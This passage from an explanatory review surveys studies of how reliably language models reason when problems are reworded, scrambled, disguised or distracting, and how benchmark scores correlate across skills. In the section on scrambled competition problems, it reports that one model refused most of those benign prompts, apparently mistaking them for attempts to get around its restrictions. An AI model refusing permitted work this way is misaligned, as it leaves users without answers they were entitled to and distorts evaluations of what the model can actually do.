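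Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, checked the full set and confirmed that the new questions contain larger numbers. They retested 20 of the open-weight models (models that anyone can download), using a statistical method that gives each question its own baseline difficulty. Only eight models showed a significant change, and in four of these the effect disappeared after allowing for the larger numbers.

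The remaining failures had different causes. Phi-2, a small model, no longer did worse on altered problems when it wrote a program and left the calculation to a computer, so its trouble was probably arithmetic. Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation for the failures of Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B than that the models were repeating patterns from training.

A result that falls short of significance doesn't rule out an effect, and 22 of the 25 models in the 2024 paper scored higher on the original questions. But all 25 answered the same questions, so slightly harder new versions would have lowered all their scores. Lower scores on the questions with changed numbers are therefore weak evidence that these models were recalling answers, and almost no evidence in the case of GPT-4o, which lost only 0.1 points.

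Chance can't explain the 32-point loss when irrelevant statements were added. The main objection to that result is that the statements were ambiguous. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a rerun from March 2026, tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant statements, so the rerun used 945 new ones that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. On the full set, scores dropped about as much as in the original paper. GPT-5.5 then kept only the 117 questions whose added statements it judged truly irrelevant. On those, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

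GPT-5.5 kept, for example, a statement about a discount for buying at least 50 anchors, in a question about a smaller order. It removed a statement that officials had reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point baskets as two-pointers. That change could affect the player's total, so a model that takes it into account isn't reasoning badly.

Using an AI model as the judge could bias this result, though. If models tend to read too much into extra facts, GPT-5.5 would probably label those facts as ambiguous, and the filter would remove the questions that expose the tendency. Claude Opus also judged the statements and kept 36% of them, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, and the drops on its selection were again indistinguishable from zero. This helps somewhat, but Claude Opus could share the same tendency, so human judges would be better.

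The rerun used the version of GPT-4o that was current when the 2024 paper came out, and that version also did well on the filtered questions. So progress since 2024 can't fully explain the smaller effect, and some of the original drop probably came from unclear questions. Unclear wording explains the failure on the kiwi problem less well, because small kiwis still count toward the total.

### Alice's brothers and sisters

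Some tests that change the numbers avoid these objections. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses a very short problem in which Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. The numbers never exceed 7, so changing them doesn't make the arithmetic hard.

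Nezhurina and colleagues made four versions of the problem with different values of N and M and gave each one to GPT-4 60 times per prompt type. GPT-4 was almost always wrong on one version and almost always right on another. Random variation could not produce such a gap if the true success rates were similar. Asking the model to think carefully didn't remove the gap.

Control questions also tested whether models could handle the individual steps. They had the same opening but asked how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, or how many girls there are in total. The last of these has the same answer as the original problem, M + 1, and also requires the model to count Alice as a girl. Models answered all of these reliably with every set of numbers, but they couldn't consistently put the steps together from the brother's point of view.

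GPT-4's uneven accuracy on versions of a problem that differed only in their numbers is among the strongest evidence that it often lacked a general method even for very simple problems. A model that had learned a procedure for counting siblings, whether by memorizing it or by reasoning it out, should have been able to use it as easily with a 3 as with a 4. Reasoning models such as o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were much more accurate on average, but their accuracy still varied strongly when only the numbers changed.

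In the same study, training Llama 3.1 8B on problems of this type raised its performance on them from zero to strong. Later success on altered problems can therefore also reflect contamination once the problems are published, so evidence of improvement should come from new problems if possible.

### Planning with and without familiar names

Planning puzzles provide the clearest record of change over time. Kambhampati's group kept giving new models the same 600 block-stacking problems. Each problem has three to five blocks and takes 2 to 16 moves. The disguised version uses unrelated words as names, and the group's early results with it supported the retrieval account.

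Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, reported that the best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the standard puzzles but less than 1% of the disguised ones. Giving GPT-4 a dictionary for translating the disguised terms back raised its success rate to only 10%. An early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the standard puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones. In case the first disguise had leaked into training data, the researchers also tested o1-preview on puzzles with random strings instead of words, and it solved 37.3%.

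Valmeekam and colleagues described this as a move from approximate retrieval towards approximate reasoning, but they found that o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 larger puzzles with ordinary names, which needed at least 20 moves. When the group changed 100 puzzles so that no solution existed, the model correctly labelled 27% of them unsolvable and produced a full but useless plan for 54%. A conventional planning program solved all 600 original puzzles in about a quarter of a second each.

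Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much harder tasks and tested models as recent as 2026's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took eight types of problem from a 2023 planning competition, including block-stacking, deliveries and the box-pushing game Sokoban, and generated 45 new tasks of each type. Some of the block puzzles had hundreds of blocks. The models had to produce complete plans without tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

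Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, while the best conventional planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per task. When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini solved 231, a drop of 5.7%, and the planner still solved 234.

| Model | Test | Standard names | Disguised names | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 600 small block puzzles | 210 | 1 | 99.5% |
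| Llama 3.1 405B | 600 small block puzzles | 376 | 5 | 98.7% |
| o1-preview | 600 small block puzzles | 587 | 317 | 46.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 360 harder tasks | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 360 harder tasks | 157 | 93 | 40.8% |
| GPT-5 | 360 harder tasks | 205 | 152 | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 360 harder tasks | 233 | 203 | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 360 harder tasks | 245 | 231 | 5.7% |

The two tests differ in difficulty and in how they disguise the names, so the first three rows are not directly comparable with the rest. Within each test, models that solved more standard tasks tended to fail a smaller share of them when the names changed.

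Despite the disguise, Gemini's written reasoning often identified block-stacking, Sokoban and two other types of task from their structure alone, but it never identified the remaining four types. This recognition would help the retrieval account if it explained why Gemini lost so little, but it doesn't seem to. Added up by type, the results show that Gemini lost 7 of 104 solved tasks on the types it recognised and 7 of 141 on those it didn't.

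Even the 5.7% may overstate how much Gemini depended on the names. It did slightly better on the disguised delivery tasks than on the standard ones (34 versus 30), so differences of a few tasks are probably noise. It also wrote much longer reasoning on disguised tasks and sometimes reached its length limit, which may have caused some of the failures.

These results don't settle whether Gemini reasons generally or has a large library of planning procedures. On block puzzles it often used a well-known method, putting every block on the table and then building the goal from scratch. Its performance was also more uneven than that of conventional planners. In a set of 45 tasks about planetary rovers, it solved 16 with the standard names, while the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The planners also need only one processor core, while models like Gemini need large clusters of specialised chips.

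Still, much of the early support for the retrieval account came from failures on disguised puzzles. If GPT-4's failure counts as evidence for that account, Gemini's success counts as evidence against it, at least against the version in which models depend on familiar words.

### Competition problems in scrambled text

The Robust Reasoning Benchmark (Golikov et al., April 2026) applies 13 transformations to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME without changing the mathematics or the answer. Some replace words with their opposites or insert "not not" before adjectives and numbers. Others mix two problems together line by line, word by word or letter by letter, or reverse the order of sentences, words or letters. The rest write the text into a grid, for example in a zigzag or around the edge of a rectangle. The prompt explains the rule for any transformation that needs decoding.

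The strongest models handled the altered problems well. GPT-5.4's score fell 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell 8%. The five open-weight models did much worse, with average drops of up to 54%, and some scored zero on particular transformations.

Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but for a different reason. It refused to process most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training led it to treat scrambled text as an attempt to get around its restrictions, since people often use such text that way. Because Claude didn't attempt these problems, its score is weak evidence about whether it could have solved them. Anyone who compared only the averages would wrongly conclude that it was about as fragile as a model with 7 billion parameters.

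On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth across the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. The two tasks are almost the same for a person with a pencil, but a language model receives text as a single sequence of tokens, which often contain several letters each. To read down a column, it has to pick out single characters that are far apart in that sequence. The lower score therefore probably has more to do with how the model takes in text than with how it does mathematics.

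In another experiment, Golikov and colleagues gave models several unscrambled problems in one prompt and scored only the last. The open-weight models did worse on that problem than when they were given it alone, so long stretches of earlier work evidently interfere with later reasoning. Decoding a scrambled problem also produces a lot of text before the mathematics begins. One small model wrote an average of 27,000 tokens on the rectangle task without getting a single answer right. Some of the losses on scrambled problems may therefore come from the length of the work rather than the unfamiliar form.

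Small losses like GPT-5.4's need careful interpretation. In *TEMPER* (2026), rewriting problems in emotional language lowered the accuracy of GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and o3 by 1–3%, which was not statistically significant with 200–400 problems. The study used McNemar's test, which counts the problems that the new wording breaks (a) and the problems that it fixes (b):

χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b)

Suppose that, out of 300 problems, a model solves 10 only in the original wording and 4 only in the new wording. Its accuracy falls by 2 points, but χ² is 2.6, below the usual significance threshold of 3.84. A fall in accuracy across several models makes a small real effect more plausible, but an effect this small could hardly explain much of current models' uneven competence.

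### What still breaks

Small models remain very sensitive to wording. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) tested three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on grade-school problems. They changed the characters' names or rewrote numbers in an equivalent form, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". Between 28.8% and 45.1% of the problems went from a right answer to a wrong one. These figures don't subtract the problems that went from wrong to right, so the net loss in accuracy was probably smaller. Even so, a reliable reasoner would not change so many answers because of a new name or number format.

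Similar failures can also have different internal causes, either a fault in one place or many small differences spread through the network. Han and colleagues took internal values from a model's successful run on a problem's original wording and inserted them, one layer at a time, into its failed run on the new wording. This repaired 43 of 60 failures in Llama 3 8B, but only 3 of 60 in Mistral 7B and none in Qwen2.5 7B.

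Ordinary typing errors still affect some of the strongest models. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (August 2026) found that simulated keyboard mistakes lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4's reasoning mode by an average of 14.7 percentage points on samples of 100 questions. This was the largest drop among the frontier systems in the study, and larger than the drop in the same model's standard mode.

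That seems hard to reconcile with GPT-5.4's 3% loss on scrambled competition problems. The difference is possibly because Golikov's transformations are reversible and come with instructions, whereas a typing error can destroy information without warning. If a mistake changes a digit, even a perfect reasoner can't recover the original problem. But the loss from typing errors may also reflect a weakness in guessing what the writer meant. The two explanations need different tests.

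Impossible problems are a more consistent weakness. Golsefid expanded the 100 questions behind *GSM-Symbolic* into 4,473 tests and gave them to o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and a small open-weight model, phi4-mini. The stronger models handled rewording well. All four did badly on questions with an impossible premise, calculating an answer instead of pointing out the impossibility. They were much better at noticing that a question lacked essential information.

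All four models also fell below 80% of their normal accuracy when the prompt contained conflicting instructions, such as an order to ignore part of the problem. This drop is weaker evidence about reasoning, because a model that follows the wrong instruction may still understand the mathematics. Following the wrong instruction is still a practical weakness. All four models were older or smaller ones, so the results may not hold for the best models of late 2026.

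Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, found a related gap in planning. They gave open-weight models of up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 questions of eight kinds. Some asked whether an action is possible now, or what would follow from it. Others asked whether the planner could ever reach a certain state, or which intermediate steps every successful plan must include. The pattern of right and wrong answers fitted a model with two separate abilities:

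P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the levels of those abilities that the question requires, and σ converts each difference into a probability. Because the probabilities multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A model with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.2 would answer correctly 19% of the time.

Larger models and longer reasoning brought better reasoning about single actions, but barely any improvement in reasoning about what is reachable at all. This resembles o1-preview's difficulty with unsolvable puzzles, although the models and tests differ. It suggests that a model may score well at finding plans and still be poor at telling when no plan exists. Huang and colleagues didn't test frontier models, so it's unclear whether this remains true of them.

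Misleading conversations also cause problems for recent frontier models. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (September 2026) tested GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 in multi-turn scientific conversations. The alterations included confusing correlation with causation, steering the model towards a wrong line of reasoning, and pressing it to accept an authority's view. The models' scores fell steeply in some conditions and slightly in others. Because the tests require both reasoning and resistance to bad suggestions, a lower score alone can't show that a model lacks the relevant scientific procedure.

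### Would people do any better?

People make mistakes on altered problems too. The ICLR Blogposts analysis points out that someone who understands a word problem can still copy a number wrongly or forget to carry a digit, so we shouldn't expect identical scores on every version. This is surely right, but the analysis doesn't measure how often people make such mistakes on the same questions.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys evidence that models share several human biases, including the content effect, a tendency to reason worse about abstract or unfamiliar material. On this view, we should expect a humanlike reasoner to do somewhat worse on puzzles with random names, and it would be a mistake to make the standard a performance that doesn't depend on names at all. Conventional planners meet that standard, and they aren't considered generally intelligent.

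Jaggedness is a comparison with people, so the useful quantity is the model's loss minus the human loss on the same alteration. If people solved 10% fewer puzzles when random strings replaced the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss of 5.7% would make it less sensitive to names than people are. If people lost nothing, the 5.7% would count as a small remaining weakness. Golikov and colleagues required their transformations to be simple enough for a person to decode with pen and paper, but that requirement doesn't show how many people would finish without an error.

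The argument that people make similar mistakes is much less convincing for the largest early failures. A tired person might forget to count Alice among her brother's sisters, but would be unlikely to do so almost every time with one pair of small numbers and almost never with another. GPT-4's drop from 210 solved block puzzles to 1 when the terms were disguised is also too large to be an ordinary slip, especially since a dictionary of those terms barely helped.

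## Simple everyday questions that strong models get wrong

Strong models get some questions wrong even when the questions haven't been altered. In February 2026, people on social media began asking chatbots for advice about getting a car washed: "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The short distance strongly suggests walking, and the question doesn't include the fact that the car must come too.

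### What 53 models and 10,000 people chose

That month, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models for Opper, a company that routes requests to many AI systems. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 correctly chose to drive. Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times, and only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Another 15 were right some of the time, and 33 never were, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With only ten tries, a model that is right 80% of the time would still get a perfect score about one time in nine.

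Many people assumed that humans would fail too, so the data company Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same two options. Of these, 71.5% chose to drive, which is lower than Wunderlich expected. Seven models did better than that, and GPT-5 was about level, with seven correct answers out of ten. But the human and model figures measure different things, because each person answered once and each model answered ten times. We don't know whether the other 28.5% of people misunderstood the question or clicked too fast. Someone who clicked "walk" carelessly would probably not do it ten times in a row, as 33 of the models did.

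A correct answer doesn't show that a model accounted for the requirement, either. On the single try, Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving because walking burns calories and producing food to replace them causes pollution. In the ten later runs, it gave the same argument but recommended walking every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, oddly had a perfect score when much stronger models didn't. It may have accounted for the requirement, or it may just tend to recommend driving.

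### The requirement shifts the curve without flattening it

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, examined the probabilities behind the answers. They used seven open-weight models, ended each prompt with the word "Final:", and compared how likely each model was to continue with "walk" or "drive":

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A score above zero favours walking and a score below zero favours driving. At 2.3, walking is about ten times as likely as driving.

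Next they varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop. For coffee, it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. For the car wash, driving is right at every distance. If a model treated the car's presence as decisive, its car-wash score would stay below zero however short the trip. If it treated the requirement as just one more reason to drive, the car-wash curve would look like the coffee curve moved down by a roughly constant amount δ:

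s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee, d) + δ

All seven models followed the shifted curve. The correlation between each model's two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, and the average shift ranged from −2.0 to −10.1. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Coffee score at 10 m | Car-wash score at 10 m | Average shift | Shortest tested distance at which it favours driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
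| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models to favour driving in the original question, and it did so in all six phrasings. It had little initial preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a modest shift toward driving was enough to make it right. Qwen3-4B had the largest shift of any model but still got all six phrasings wrong because its preference for walking was so strong. Some models are more confident than others about everything, so their scores aren't strictly comparable, but accuracy on this question is still a poor guide to how much a model responds to the requirement.

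A curve that falls with distance isn't an error in itself. Li and colleagues ran similar tests, varying the price at a cheap shop that couldn't provide the needed service, and the distance to carry a heavy purchase home. The paired curves again had similar shapes, but the shift between them was large enough that most models chose correctly at every value. So a model that weighs a requirement against a cue can still be reliable if it gives the requirement enough weight. We also don't know what the human curve looks like. People might well make more mistakes at 50 metres than at 5 kilometres.

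The method also doesn't let the model write out its reasoning, so it measures a first inclination. In Wunderlich's test, which asked for a reason, GPT-OSS-120B chose to drive only once in ten tries. The curves are good evidence of how these models answer immediately, but much weaker evidence of how they answer after reasoning.

### Asking again without the requirement

A model that always recommends driving will get the car-wash question right even if its answer doesn't depend on the car having to be there. A second question that doesn't require the car, such as whether to walk to the car wash to buy a gift card, can reveal this.

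Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of this kind, called CORE-100. The two versions usually differ by a word or two. In one pair the object is a couch, which is too heavy to carry, and in the other version it is a lamp. Each pair offers an option that respects the requirement, such as driving, and an option that the cue suggests, such as walking. In July 2026 the team gave the pairs to ten models, asking each question seven times, and calculated selectivity:

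S = P(constrained answer | requirement applies) − P(constrained answer | requirement removed)

The constrained answer is the one the requirement calls for. A model that always gives it has an S of 1 − 1 = 0, and a model that never gives it also has an S of 0. A perfect S is 1. Claude Opus 4.6 has an S of 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, and GPT-5.4 has an S of 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61.

| | Constrained answer when the requirement applies | Constrained answer when it does not | S (from unrounded figures) |
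|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, so it would come first with a perfect score on the usual kind of test, which includes only questions where the requirement applies. It comes fourth on selectivity because in 19 of the 100 pairs it usually acted as if the requirement still applied after the edit had removed it.

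GPT-5.4 made both kinds of mistake. The requirements it missed were all of the car-wash type, in which some object has to be at the destination. It was right 47% of the time on these and 100% of the time on every other type. Sixteen of the 100 pairs are of the car-wash type, and the errors on them account for its whole shortfall from 1.00 to 0.92. So the viral question exposed a real and fairly specific weakness. Across all ten models, average accuracy was 73% on this type and at least 92% on the others.

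The human score of 0.87 is probably too high. Li and colleagues kept a question only if at least four of five raters agreed on the answer, then used the same ratings to score the raters. Under that rule the raters could not have scored below 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, however badly they did on the discarded questions. Selectivity also weights both errors equally, although one is often worse than the other. Someone who drives 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, while someone who walks to get their car washed has to go home and start again. A cautious default may be sensible for an assistant that can't ask questions, but it isn't evidence that the assistant noticed the requirement.

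### Having an ability and using it

Linguists distinguish competence, which is what a speaker is able to do, from performance, which is what the speaker does on a given occasion. Similarly, a model might get the car wash question wrong because it doesn't know that a car must be present to be washed, or because it knows this but doesn't use it.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, varying how much help the prompt gave and repeating the question 20 times under each condition. With no help, the model recommended walking every time. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, the model corrected itself in 95% of cases. That follow-up nearly gives the answer away, so it shows only that the model understands the point once someone raises it.

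Two other conditions are more informative. In one, Jo added facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, and the model was right 6 times out of 20. In the other, Jo supplied no facts about the car but told the model to describe the situation and the task before choosing an action, and it was right 17 times out of 20. It had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes, and as getting the person there in the three failures. This is quite strong evidence that Sonnet 4.5 already had the relevant knowledge, although it comes from one model and one question.

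The order of the steps seems to matter too. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 100 times out of 100 with the same instructions. When the instructions were part of a prompt of more than 60 lines for an interview-coaching product, it was right 0 times out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another. The long prompt also told the model to lead with specifics. One reply gave its answer first, "Short answer: Walk.", and then correctly worked out that the car had to be there. The long prompt differed in many other ways, though, so the order may not explain the whole drop.

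Jo never tested a version in which walking was right, so the instructions could have just made the model favour driving. Li and colleagues checked for this when they tested three general instructions on four models: to think step by step, to list the conditions for reaching the goal, and to break the goal into steps. Only one of the twelve combinations produced a statistically significant gain in selectivity, of 0.04. Listing the conditions left GPT-5.4's accuracy almost unchanged where the requirement applied, and increased how often it inferred requirements that weren't there.

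But the same instruction had helped GPT-5.4 on an earlier and looser test by the same team. The share of questions it got right in all ten tries rose from 72% to 82% where the requirement applied, and from 59% to 71% where it didn't. If the instruction had only made the model more cautious, the second figure would have fallen. The tests differ in wording, format and grading, so it's hard to know which result to trust more. Stating the missing fact, for example that the couch is too heavy to carry, did help on CORE-100. It raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 80% to 97% and GPT-5.4's from 92% to 97%, while an irrelevant remark of the same length had almost no effect. This suggests that these models often fail to think of a requirement they can use once it is stated.

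### Questions built to distract

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) introduces SaliTrap, a benchmark with much heavier distraction. Each of its 1,145 questions is about a plan that cannot work. In one, a worker needs to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, 8 kilograms at a time, and the model is asked for the number of trips and the transport cost. In another, a student wants to study the day after tomorrow to raise the mark on an exam that is already over. The questions contain six distracting numbers on average, and models did worse on questions with more of them.

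The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of the questions. GPT-5.5 avoided it in 45.5%, and eight models were below 30%. Opus 4.7 raised no objection in 31.1% of the questions. In another 13.5%, it pointed out the problem but did the calculation anyway.

These percentages don't measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues built the benchmark by giving draft questions to four strong models, keeping the ones that a model failed, and rewriting the ones that were too easy to see through. All four, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, were among the 12 models they later tested. The benchmark also has no human baseline, and a person skimming a paragraph full of prices and distances might miss the funnel too. Some of the failures are debatable. A reply could count as a failure if it says the sand will run out of the funnel and then adds that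 38 trips would be enough with a proper container, though many users would find that reply helpful.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge. They took the cases in which four of the models had noticed the trap but carried on anyway, removed the story and the numbers, and asked only whether the underlying claim was physically possible. The models then answered correctly in 90% to 97% of cases.

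Wu and colleagues conclude that models' failures on these questions come from suppressed knowledge. The experiment can't establish that for all the failures, because it left out every case in which the model had noticed nothing. They fill some of this gap with another experiment, in which they reran the whole benchmark after telling two models to check first whether the tools and conditions in each question could do the job. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate of answering with no objection fell from 43% to 5%, and GLM-5.1's fell from 27% to 0.4%, so the models could spot most of the traps they had missed. However, they still avoided only 42.5% and 57.4% of the traps, often because they noticed the problem and carried on. Since SaliTrap has no matching questions with workable plans, we can't tell how often the same warning would make a model object to a good plan.

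### What kind of failure this is

Missing knowledge is a poor explanation for most of these results. If a model lacked the knowledge that a car wash needs a car, it could not correct its answer when challenged, and telling it to describe the task first would not help much. In one of Wunderlich's runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 even mentioned that the car might have to go through the wash, but still chose walking as its answer.

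Recalled answers don't explain the pattern either. We wouldn't expect a model reciting a stored reply to change its preference smoothly over 14 distances, or to shift towards driving when the errand changes from coffee to a car wash. Reliance on a cue explains both the curves and the mistakes. The model has learned to associate short trips with walking, and the need to have the car at the car wash weakens that tendency but doesn't always override it. Reliance on cues also explains why accuracy rose from 70% to 84% when Li and colleagues weakened the misleading cue in 19 other everyday scenarios.

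All of this is consistent with the retrieval account. If a model is a database of programs, as Chollet suggests, the question might call up the wrong program, one that uses distance to choose how to travel. But a system that reasons well when it has space to work, and answers from habit when it doesn't, would make the same mistakes. The car-wash failure is therefore good evidence that models often answer from cues, but weak evidence about whether they can do better. Its likelihood ratio between retrieval and general reasoning is probably close to 1.

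People make similar mistakes. In 1981 the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered "two", even though they knew that the ark was Noah's. Nobody concludes from this that they can't reason. The comparison is imperfect, because a person who spots the trick usually keeps it in mind, whereas a model can identify the problem with the funnel and then schedule the workers anyway.

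When a model gives bad advice, it makes no difference to the user whether the model lacked the ability to answer well or had it and didn't use it. The distinction matters more for predicting what the model could do with a different prompt or more time to think.

### How newer models do

Letting models think before answering made a large difference in consumer chat apps. In May 2026 the blogger chorrocks, in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, asked the question with a distance of 100 feet. GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all failed with thinking off, and all but GPT-5.4 passed with it on. Claude Opus 4.7 passed. Each result comes from a single run, and the four failing answers were identically worded, so they may not be independent. Thinking also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In April, DeepSeek R1 reached the right answer in its reasoning, but then treated the question as a riddle and switched to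 walking.

By then the famous question had also become a bad test. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, research scientist Marina Danilevsky says that examples like this stop working once they are on Reddit, because models have learned them. Models with web search can also look up the answer. When Opper later had a panel of models vote on the question, one cited the published test results to support its choice.

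The strongest models do well on new questions too. On the car-wash type of requirement in CORE-100, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were right 96% of the time. When the requirement was absent, all four were too cautious in 12% to 19% of cases, which is fairly close to the raters' 10%.

SimpleBench, a test designed to favour people, has a longer record of scores. It contains more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and verbal tricks. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% in 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro led the leaderboard in November 2025 with 76.4%. Claude Fable reached 81.9% in June 2026, according to Doroshenko, and Tabbit reports 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 that September. The best model now scores slightly above the human baseline of 83.7%.

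The lead is too small to mean much. The human figure comes from nine people who answered only some of the questions, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page. With about 200 questions, a score near 85% has a standard error of roughly 2.5 points, almost as large as the lead. But a rise of 45 points in about two years is far too big to be noise, and it makes failure on simple everyday questions look much less like a fixed limit of language models than it did when o1-preview came out.

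## Why models that are better at one thing tend to be better at others

The newer models that do better on SimpleBench's everyday questions also do better at competition mathematics and programming. In practice, a high score on one test is a good predictor of a high score on another. We would expect a much weaker correlation if a model were a collection of separate skills, each only as good as the training data behind it.

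### From correlations to a general factor

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if models' scores on two benchmarks lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if they show no linear trend, and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one. A correlation matrix is a table of the correlations between every pair of benchmarks. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on different mental tests all correlated positively, and proposed that a single general ability explained this.

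Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that could reproduce such a table. With one factor, the equation is:

z = λ × g + e

Here z is a model's score on a benchmark, in standard deviations above or below the average model, and g is the model's position on the general factor. The loading λ describes how closely the benchmark follows that factor, and e covers everything specific to the benchmark, including luck.

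*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied this method to the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, taken from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Loadings ran from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Squaring these loadings shows that the factor accounted for 59% of the variance in scores on the first benchmark and 89% on the second. A comparison with random data did not support adding another factor.

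The 75% sounds like a discovery about how models work, but a figure of this kind is mostly a restatement of the average correlation. If K benchmarks all correlate with each other at r, the largest component accounts for this share of the variance:

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks in a July 2026 snapshot. The average correlation was 0.79, for which the formula gives a share of 81%. The measured share was 79.4%, compared with about 8% for twelve unrelated benchmarks.

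Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the first component typically accounts for only 40–60% of the variance in tests of people. By this measure, models' abilities are more unified than ours, which is hard to reconcile with models winning olympiad medals but misreading clocks, unless it measures something other than jaggedness. The samples also differ. A leaderboard mixes small, old models with the newest large ones, which is a bit like giving children and adults the same tests, and almost any two abilities would correlate in such a group.

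### Rising together without evening out

Suppose three models have the following scores:

| | Programming | Mathematics | Clock reading | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Model C | 55 | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| Model B | 70 | 90 | 40 | 50 |

Every pair of columns has a correlation of exactly 1, and a single factor explains all the variance between models. Yet each model scores 50 points lower on reading clocks than on mathematics, so the gap is the same for A and B.

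Factor analysis misses the gap because it begins by subtracting each benchmark's average. In raw points, the equation is:

score = μ + σ × (λ × g + e)

Here μ is the average score on the benchmark and σ is the spread of scores across models. In this example, the gap within each model comes entirely from differences in μ between the three tasks, and the analysis removes those differences at the start.

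Unevenness can grow even under a perfect general factor, because correlations measure whether abilities rise together, not whether they rise at the same rate. If B scored 45, 90 and 12, and C scored halfway between A and B on everything, all the correlations would still be 1, but the gap between B's highest and lowest scores would be 78 points.

The discarded part is large in real data. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. About 43% of the variation in raw scores came from which of six benchmarks a model took. Some benchmarks are harder for everybody, including people, so this figure doesn't measure jaggedness. But any jaggedness these models share is part of that 43%, which a general factor can't measure.

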